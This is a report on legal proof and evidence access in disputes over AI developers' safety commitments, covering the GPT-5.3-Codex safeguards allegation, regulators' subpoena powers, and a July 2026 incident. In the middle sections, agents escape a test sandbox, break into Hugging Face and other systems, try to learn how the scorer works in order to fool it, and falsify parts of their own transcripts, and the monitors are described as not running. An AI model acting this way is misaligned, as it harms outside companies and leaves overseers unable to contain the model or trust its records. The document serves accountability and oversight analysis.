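# Burden of Proof and Access to Evidence in Disputes over AI Safety Commitments

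## What has to be proved when a developer is accused of breaking a safety commitment?

A safety commitment is a promise by an AI developer about how it will test its models, what safeguards it will apply, how it will secure the models or when it will report incidents. Developers make some of these promises voluntarily and others in contracts, and the law requires a growing number. The best-known are in the safety policies that developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) began to publish in September 2023. In most of these policies, the developer promises to add certain safeguards or hold a model back if tests show that it has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*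 (2025). All twelve include some safeguards on deployment, but only nine give conditions for halting a deployment, and only nine address when or how often to test.

The adjudicator who decides whether a developer kept a safety commitment may be a court, a regulator, an arbitrator or a panel. The claimant is the party that alleges a breach. Both depend on developer records, meaning evaluation results, training logs, deployment records and internal messages, and the accused company holds nearly all of them. Because of this imbalance, the rules about who must prove what can determine the outcome of a case before anyone has looked closely at the facts.

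Until recently, a developer that broke a safety commitment faced little beyond embarrassment. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), California's SB 53 has since January 2026 required large developers to follow their own published frameworks or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Some proposals would also require the developer to post a bond, which is money it puts up in advance and forfeits, in whole or part, if an adjudicator finds a breach.

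As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have posted a bond of this kind, though there are proposals. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes a similar-sounding catastrophe bond with a different trigger. A developer would issue the bond through a separate legal entity, which would hold investors' money as collateral and pay it out after a disaster. It is usually obvious when a disaster has happened, but a forfeitable bond depends on facts that are much harder for outsiders to see, such as whether a company ran a particular test before anything went wrong.

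### The example bond and the vocabulary of proof

Under a hypothetical $100 million bond, a developer loses the money if it puts a model into wide use, inside or outside the company, without first running a list of named dangerous-capability tests, or if it fails to keep the results for five years. The second condition supports the first, because a developer that had skipped a test could otherwise claim that it ran the test and threw the results away. The five-year period has a precedent in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories must keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least that long, according to Kodama and Chen.

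Suppose a claimant alleges that the developer skipped the biological-weapons test. Lawyers divide proof into two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to bring forward enough evidence for the adjudicator to consider the issue. A claimant with only a suspicion loses before the developer has to answer, but one who can point to a published list of results with the biology test missing probably gets past this stage. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the adjudicator, and the party that carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the only surviving log could equally well record a completed test or an aborted one, the developer forfeits its $100 million only if it carries the burden of persuasion.

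The standard of proof determines how convinced the adjudicator must be. An adjudicator who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that nobody ran the test would order forfeiture under a "more likely than not" standard but refuse it under a "clear and convincing" standard.

Two further devices deal with gaps in the evidence. Under a rebuttable presumption, once the claimant proves one fact, the adjudicator treats a second as proved unless the other side disproves it. The bond contract might provide, for example, that a test with no dated result on file at launch counts as not run until the developer proves otherwise. An adverse inference is a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. If the developer wiped its evaluation server after receiving the complaint, the adjudicator could conclude that the logs would have shown that the test was not run. Legislators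 or contracting parties usually write a presumption in advance, while an adjudicator draws an adverse inference after specific evidence turns out to be missing.

### Which records would prove a breach

To win forfeiture under the first condition, the claimant has to show that the commitment applied, that the developer missed the test and that no exception held. For example, the contract might let a safety committee accept an equivalent test. The claimant has to prove the second condition separately. The evidence for each point is in a different set of developer records.

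| What the claimant must show | Meaning under the example bond | Developer records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The commitment applied | The model was in wide use by a certain date, and the list of tests covered it | Deployment records: launch dates, internal access lists, usage counts for each model version |
| The developer missed the test | No valid run of a named test came before that date | Evaluation results with timestamps; training logs that tie the tested version to the version in use |
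| No exception held | Nobody with authority had accepted a substitute or waived the test on permitted grounds | Internal messages, minutes and sign-offs of the people who approved the launch |
| The developer failed to keep the results | Results are missing less than five years after the test | Storage, backup and deletion logs |

A missed test is hard to prove because the claimant needs the complete set of files and some assurance that the set is complete, whereas a developer can often prove that it ran a test by producing a single authentic file.

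Training logs matter because the model that a developer tests is often slightly different from the one it releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with a programming model in February, reports that two outside organisations, Irregular and Apollo Research, examined what OpenAI called a near-final, representative version. Much of the red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a model's safeguards, used earlier models. The near-final version may well have been close enough to the released one, but only a record of what changed afterwards could establish that.

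A bond contract should also state whether the standard of proof applies to each element separately or to the claim as a whole, because the choice can determine whether $100 million is forfeited. Suppose the adjudicator finds each of the three elements 75 percent likely and treats them as independent. The chance that all three are true is then 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42 percent. An adjudicator who applies "more likely than not" to each element orders forfeiture, while one who applies it to the whole claim refuses. For the whole claim to pass 50 percent, each element would have to reach about 79 percent. Real elements are seldom independent (a company that skipped a test without permission may also have left no trace of a waiver), so the gap between the two methods is usually smaller.

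### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

A dispute from February 2026 shows how some of these elements can be present without others. On 5 February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software and carries out long programming tasks. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity on our preparedness framework", in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

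The Midas Project, a nonprofit AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without misalignment safeguards that the framework required at this level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply. Misalignment safeguards are meant to stop the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. They are separate from the safeguards against malicious users, which OpenAI had put in place and described at length.

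In response, OpenAI conceded that the wording of its framework was ambiguous but said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. On the facts, it said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

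Critics rejected both parts. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not definitively prove that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

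### What the published documents could settle

The rating can be proved without internal records. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive proof that the model reached the High threshold. But the model had passed the indicative thresholds on all three of its cyber evaluations, so OpenAI wrote that it could not rule High out and would treat the model as High, which activated the associated safeguards. Altman's post was a little blunter, but nobody disputes the designation.

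The wording is public too, though an adjudicator would have to interpret it. The framework's table has separate columns for capability thresholds, the risks they create and safeguards. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", without any condition about autonomy. The phrase OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with", appears only in the risk column, where the company describes a model that could evade its monitoring and sandboxes.

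On a plain reading, this favours the Midas Project. OpenAI has a respectable counter-argument, because the heading of the safeguards column describes them as guidelines specific to each risk, and the company described the risk that calls for misalignment safeguards as arising with autonomy. A separate table in the framework also makes autonomy a trigger, providing for a "misalignment" safeguards report when a model with long-range autonomy has High capability in any of the tracked areas. But that entry also supports the Midas Project, because if autonomy were always necessary, the requirement in the cybersecurity row would add almost nothing.

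The only outside reading from before anyone had a stake in the answer is Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, posted in April 2025. He took High cyber capability to trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but added "probably". That seems about right. The framework's text supports the Midas Project's reading strongly enough to meet a "more likely than not" standard, but perhaps not a "clear and convincing" one.

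A less noticed passage in OpenAI's framework lists claims that the company might use to show that it is safe from a misaligned model, and the first is that the model lacks the capability to act autonomously. So even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have relied on a lack of autonomy, but it would have had to make the argument in a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which it sets out how well its safeguards work and what risk remains. On OpenAI's reading, no such report was due unless the model had autonomy. The meaning of "in conjunction with" therefore largely determines who has to prove what about autonomy.

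And autonomy is where proof is thinnest. The framework defines it as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction. In the system card OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for this and leaned on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The published results point both ways:

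- GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80 percent of the scenarios in OpenAI's simulated network attacks, against 53 percent for its predecessor, and the company itself saw signs of improved long-horizon autonomy. US government testers watched the model keep making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours.
- It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and executing multi-stage operations, and it still failed the hardest scenarios that involved evading defences.

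On this evidence, a claimant who had to prove autonomy would probably lose, but OpenAI might well lose if it had to prove the absence of autonomy. OpenAI took both approaches in a single document. It assumed the dangerous level of cyber capability because it could not rule that level out. For autonomy, it had no robust test and went ahead because there was no positive evidence of it.

Some of the evidence on whether OpenAI lacked the disputed safeguards is also public. The company had been monitoring internal use of its Codex models for five months, but asynchronously, so a reviewer would learn of bad behaviour only after it happened. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. That admission would easily satisfy a claimant's burden of production. It does not prove that every other safeguard was missing, and the system card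 also mentions alignment training and misalignment evaluations.

### What only internal records could settle

The requirement applies to large-scale internal deployment, so the public launch did not by itself trigger it. OpenAI confirmed that it was using GPT-5.3-Codex internally. Only deployment records would show how many employees or automated systems used it, and from what date, and the table gives no numerical threshold for "large-scale".

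An adjudicator would also want the papers of the Safety Advisory Group, the panel of OpenAI leaders that reviews test results and recommends safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI reports evaluation results to this group in a Capabilities Report, describes planned safeguards in a Safeguards Report, and documents the group's decisions and reasoning, so these records should exist. For cyber misuse, OpenAI has confirmed that it wrote an internal Safeguards Report and published only a summary. The equivalent papers on autonomy would show which proxy tests the experts relied on, what scores they saw and whether anyone dissented.

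OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous. Internal messages could show when staff began using the narrower meaning, which public evidence does not establish. Messages showing that staff had worked with that meaning since 2025 would support the company's account of what it intended. They would support the Midas Project if they showed that the narrower meaning first came up in the week before launch, when somebody noticed that the safeguards were not ready.

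The legal status of the promise must be proved separately. SB 53 binds a developer to its published "frontier AI framework", but a company may have more than one safety document. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is expressly its framework under the California act and is distinct from its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). Press accounts have varied as a result. Nolan described the commitments at issue as legally binding in February, but in July Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. A claimant who relied on SB 53 over the February release would have to prove which document OpenAI was using as its statutory framework at that time. A bond contract can avoid the problem by naming the document and the version.

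Loose drafting makes a breach harder to prove. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what the policy requires of the company and what it merely allows, and concluded that it guarantees no mitigation practices. If they are right, a claimant could obtain every internal record and still fail to show a breach. Numerical thresholds help, but only partly. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The score could be seen without access to internal records, but there was still a dispute over whether the commitment applied.

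The example bond is easier to adjudicate than the promise in the GPT-5.3-Codex case because it requires proof only of whether named tests took place, not of whether safeguards were good enough. OpenAI published results for a range of dangerous-capability tests at launch, but the bond also covers wide internal use, and the system card gives no start date for that use. Timestamps would be needed to establish whether the tests came first.

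### What has happened since

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator is known to have made a finding on the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation. In February the California attorney general's office, which enforces SB 53, told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed.

The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy. Even if he is right, those models were later and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their conduct is weak evidence of what it could do in February. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.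 A clearer text would help in future disputes, but it would not change what OpenAI had promised in the version that applied when GPT-5.3-Codex launched.

In September the Midas Project made new allegations that outsiders can check much more easily. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. OpenAI had committed in its Frontier Governance Framework to assess models in four risk categories and sort them into tiers. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI again said that it was confident of its compliance. Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing by comparing the documents, but outsiders can't tell from the cards whether staff assigned tiers privately. OpenAI had also promised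 to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so omitting them may not have broken the commitment.

The attorney general has since taken legal action against OpenAI over related issues. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena served in late September as part of a formal investigation of the July break-in. The state sued on 15 November. California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes the case as being about cybersecurity incidents and alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). These allegations overlap in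 subject with the February complaint, but a ruling on them would not necessarily decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the missing safeguards.

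## What could outsiders see after OpenAI's July 2026 security incident?

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended largely on documents that OpenAI had published. Five months later, the company had a security incident, and most of the evidence about it was on OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could break into software. The models were running as agents, taking long series of actions without a person directing each one. They got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July 2026, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets.

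Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public product. About 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that may have been impossible, since OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks.

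If a claimant alleged that OpenAI had broken a promise to contain or monitor such models, the case would depend heavily on what staff knew before the attack and what they did about it. OpenAI gave the main dates in a technical report on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Bearing on proof |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Some staff had notice more than six weeks before the attack |
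| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required | Staff considered the run and let it continue |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity knocked out the software that hosted the board. Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | The company knew of a serious compromise |
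| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations | It restarted the tests within two days of finding the compromise |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in and suspected an autonomous AI agent | The first public record came from the victim |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to unexpected agent activity in its own infrastructure | Detection came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended |
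| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible | It had found the link the day before |

OpenAI wrote in its report that in early July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", but also that responders had identified a message board on 27 June. Both statements are true if the people on call never passed the information up to those leaders. Only internal records, such as incident tickets and messages, could show whether they did, but the report names nobody and reproduces none of these records.

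### What the public learned, and when

Hugging Face had its own logs, which made this incident much easier to prove than most breaches of a safety commitment would be. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that Hugging Face's forensic analysis had counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies could therefore match their records, whereas no outside company would have logs to match if a developer skipped a test.

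OpenAI's account came out in pieces over the next five weeks. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged questions because the investigation was ongoing. A few days later, according to Fortune, the cloud company Modal Labs said an OpenAI agent had accessed its systems too. OpenAI's technical report describes this more narrowly, as the takeover of one customer's application hosted on Modal. OpenAI staff did not describe the May activity until 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference.

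The technical report is 37 pages long but mostly narrative. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it omits the prompt OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. It also has no code and none of the real messages between agents that staff had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face's post-mortem was a few pages shorter but included code and evidence from its systems.

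An adjudicator would probably treat OpenAI's report like any statement by an interested party. The damaging parts, such as the advice on 27 June, are easy to believe because the company had no obvious reason to invent them. The parts that help OpenAI need support from the underlying records. These include the claims that leaders did not know about the board and that the monitoring OpenAI has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

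### Access by invitation

Three outsiders saw some of the underlying records. OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

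In late July, METR published a list of what a thorough investigation would need, which The Decoder summarised. The list is a convenient standard for comparison.

| What METR said investigators need | What the three investigators got |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only. OpenAI had locked away the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, and said that its own researchers could not use it either |
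| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training |

OpenAI provided the transcripts in stages, and the early ones did not represent the full set well. When the investigators arrived on 29 July, they received about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and got about 200 others, along with the full contents of the board, which arrived late on the last day of a visit planned for two days. In their first draft, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set of data. OpenAI chose to proceed with what the investigators already had, because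 assembling the rest would take substantial extra time.

During their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested how complete the transcripts were by taking random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. They found the author of only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these transcripts.

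This time the investigators could trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured slightly more than 90 percent of it. With a sample of 100, the captured share could plausibly be between about 86 and 97 percent, still far above the earlier 30 percent. The test worked because the investigators had two sets of records to compare, although OpenAI supplied both. It measured only the main board and missed messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, which were probably a small minority.

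Three investigators could not read all this in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which they could only spot-check. It once missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models under investigation, and Wijk and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out deliberate deception in its analysis, though they saw no specific case of it. The work would have been impossible in the time without AI, but an adjudicator asked to rely on such findings would want somebody to check a sample by hand.

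Even so, the outsiders' access changed the public account. OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to test questions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. That finding also relies on AI classification, but the investigators supported it with passages from the agents' reasoning. They also found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, whereas OpenAI's report says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

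### Records outside the scope

OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read was from 7 July or later. The company explained that a model first gained administrator access to the software behind the board on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Those dates are sensible for a study of the attack, but they exclude what staff saw in late May. They also exclude 19 July, when agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

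The limits on subject matter are more important for proving a breach. The 27 June alert falls within the dates, but the seven agreed questions covered the models, their instructions and the benchmark. The parties left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes, so the public has no independent account of the decision to let the run continue. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

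The same problem would arise under the example bond, where a claimant would have to show that the model was widely used. OpenAI says only a small number of its staff used the research model. One of the seven questions was whether the models were being used internally or only tested. For the research model, Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's statement that it was not intended for production. A claimant would need deployment records to check OpenAI's account.

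### Records that OpenAI redacted

The agreement always allowed the investigators to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so it paraphrases some of the others. OpenAI also removed context about the research model's training and use, and details of some of the investigators' methods. It usually gave intellectual property as the reason.

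The published version opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. This helps readers who can't see the missing passages, because they at least have the word of people who did. But those conclusions are about how the agents behaved, and someone trying to prove what staff knew might find different passages important.

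### Records that nobody made, or that may be lost

OpenAI has monitoring systems that read its models' reasoning and flag misconduct. Before the incident it had aimed them mainly at coding work inside the company and much less at research. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by staff of two advocacy groups, quotes OpenAI's admission that the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". (One of its writers is Nathan Calvin of Encode, who also criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, so the review is hardly neutral.)

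The agents' transcripts survive, so investigators can reconstruct most of what the agents did. But they don't have the records that working monitors would have left, such as an alert on 9 July, the name of the person who received it and that person's decision. If OpenAI is right that its new monitoring would have caught the activity in time, then running the tests without it let the attack go ahead and also meant that the company had no record of a warning it might have ignored.

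Other records existed but were hard to use. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions as a check, and the estimates for those were accurate to within a few minutes, though the investigators warned that others could be off by hours. The estimates are good enough for a history of the attack, but they might not be if $100 million depended on whether a test finished before a launch.

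Accounts also conflict over what happened to the agents' first message board. Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI wiped it as a side effect of rebuilding the server that the agents had crashed. OpenAI says that it took the compromised system offline on 5 July and "preserved its storage". Both could be right if the rebuilt system started empty while the old storage survived. OpenAI's version has some support. Its report gives the time of the board's first post, on 12 May, to the minute, and Forlini mentions that staff showed messages at Black Hat from the months before the attack. Neither proves that the whole board still exists. The investigators' dataset can't settle this, because it comes from a later board that the agents started on 8 July.

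### Was this a good precedent?

Wijk and colleagues think that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation of misalignment incidents". Others objected to its terms. Common Dreams quoted Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who compared the incident with plane crashes and chemical explosions, where government investigators have legal power to compel evidence and preserve records. As far as they knew, the only people to have examined this incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They added that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it. Members of Congress called for hearings and a full investigation in a letter to OpenAI, which the Office of Rep. Casar published. Attorneys general have also pursued the matter, with legal powers that METR and Redwood lacked.

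The investigators disclosed in a footnote that METR's work relies on good relations with AI companies, and that they were conscious they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" while they were drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although they stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission makes them more credible as individuals. It also confirms the critics' main point, since any investigator who depends on future invitations will feel the same pressure, and some won't disclose it.

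There is evidence for METR's side of the argument. OpenAI had no evident obligation to give these researchers access, and it gave them more data after they had documented how much was missing. Their right to describe the terms of access probably helped, because a report openly limited to 30 percent of the activity would have done little for OpenAI's reputation. But that leverage works only on a company that wants a credible report. A developer about to forfeit a $100 million bond might prefer an inconclusive report or no report.

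The exercise therefore seems a good precedent for learning how models misbehave but a weak one for deciding whether a developer broke a promise. The critics are right about the second use because the accused company chose the dates and could redact what the public read, and the agreed questions did not cover how its staff had responded to the warnings.

### What the Safety and Security Committee knew

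OpenAI's internal overseer, the Safety and Security Committee, might also have seen more. The committee is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. In July, OpenAI told Fortune that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident. The technical report repeats that the committee provides independent oversight but does not say when anyone told the committee about the agents.

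Not For Private Gain's September review could not establish whether the committee had any role in the decisions that led to the attack, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier containment failures. It also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has dedicated staff to help it oversee the company. The agreements give the committee a contractual right to approve OpenAI's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions that right covers. The review asked OpenAI to disclose the contract's wording, the committee's resources, and what the committee heard about each incident and did in response.

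The little public information about how the committee has used its powers comes mainly from trial testimony. Its chair, Zico Kolter, said in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had held up others by asking for more information. He testified on 12 May, the same day that, according to OpenAI, an agent first posted on the message board.

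## Which records can a regulator, court or arbitrator force a developer to hand over?

The METR and Redwood researchers could read only what OpenAI agreed to show them. A state attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can instead demand documents or testimony by subpoena and ask a court to enforce it if the company refuses. Neither has to prove a breach first. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency may investigate just to check that a company is obeying the law, as long as its demands are reasonably relevant and not too vague.

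Private claimants are in a weaker position. They generally have to file a lawsuit and survive the first attempts to dismiss it before they see any internal records. In arbitration, where a privately appointed decision-maker replaces the court, they mostly get whatever access the contract provides. A right to demand records is of little use unless the company also has a duty to keep them, because nobody can force it to produce a log that it never made or has already deleted.

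### Laws written for AI developers

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that covers the most capable models.

| Law | Who can demand records | What developers must provide | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The attorney general, using general subpoena powers | Published frameworks and model reports; incident reports and risk summaries sent to the state | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
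| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives filings; the attorney general can sue | Published frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91, 92 and 101 | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Technical documentation, other information needed to judge compliance, and access to the model | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |

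SB 53 relies much more on publication than on inspection, and it gives nobody a new right to see the files behind a developer's published framework. To get them, the attorney general has to use the investigative subpoena that California's Government Code gives the heads of state departments, and go to the superior court if the company refuses. Only the attorney general can sue for the act's penalties.

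The act's retention rule covers only what a developer redacts from its published documents. A developer may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule does not cover the test logs behind the text. If a developer published one sentence saying that it had run a biological-weapons test, and redacted nothing, the rule would not require it to keep anything. The example bond's duty to keep test results would add a protection that SB 53 lacks.

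A claimant may struggle to show that SB 53 applies. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it requires developers of such models to publish and follow a framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million. A claimant can establish revenue fairly easily, but usually only the developer knows how much computing was used to train a model.

Developers must send some useful documents to the state without being asked. They must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Those summaries could help someone prove that a developer had put an untested model into wide internal use, but the act exempts them from public-records requests.

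New York's legislature originally went further. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep the records for five years after the model's deployment ended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the basis that the legislature would amend it. The amended act largely follows California's approach and appears to drop the duty to keep such detailed test records.

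The European Commission has the widest powers of the three. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation that the act requires, and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are inadequate, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses a request or gives incomplete or misleading answers. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

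These articles do not let the Commission search a developer's offices or summon its staff for interviews, so it could get a developer's test results more easily than find out which managers had read them before a launch. The Commission can inspect the premises of very large online platforms, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act. No fine under Article 101 is publicly known, which is unsurprising after four months. The Commission may have sent requests for information without announcing them.

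The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, has better record-keeping rules than either state law. Its safety chapter commits signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, the results and the safeguards they adopted, and to give them to the AI Office on request. Signatories also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments. The transparency chapter requires them to keep each version of a model's general documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. But these records are for the Commission, which must keep them confidential, and a private claimant has no right to them.

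### OpenAI's agreement with California

A regulator can also obtain rights by contract. In October 2025, OpenAI was restructuring its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, and it wanted California's attorney general not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the promises he relied on, some of which are safety commitments. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee keeps its authority to halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

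The attorney general's rights to information are in paragraphs 17 to 20:

- The corporation publishes a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year (paragraph 17).
- Members of a nonprofit board committee are available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from the corporation every quarter or more often if needed. OpenAI agrees to provide "timely information about its operations" (paragraph 18).
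- The nonprofit gives him 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a reduction in its power over the corporation or a move of either headquarters out of California (paragraph 19).
- He can hire experts to review those changes at the nonprofit's expense, and can request and promptly receive information material to the review (paragraph 20).

Paragraph 18 of the agreement comes closest to giving the state a general right of access. An attorney general could put a missing test on the agenda for the next quarterly meeting. But OpenAI could probably satisfy the paragraph with a presentation, because paragraph 18 does not mention logs or interviews with staff whom the state selects. Paragraph 20 is firmer but applies only to the corporate changes in paragraph 19. The agreement would not entitle the state to inspect the evaluation server if OpenAI skipped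 a dangerous-capability test.

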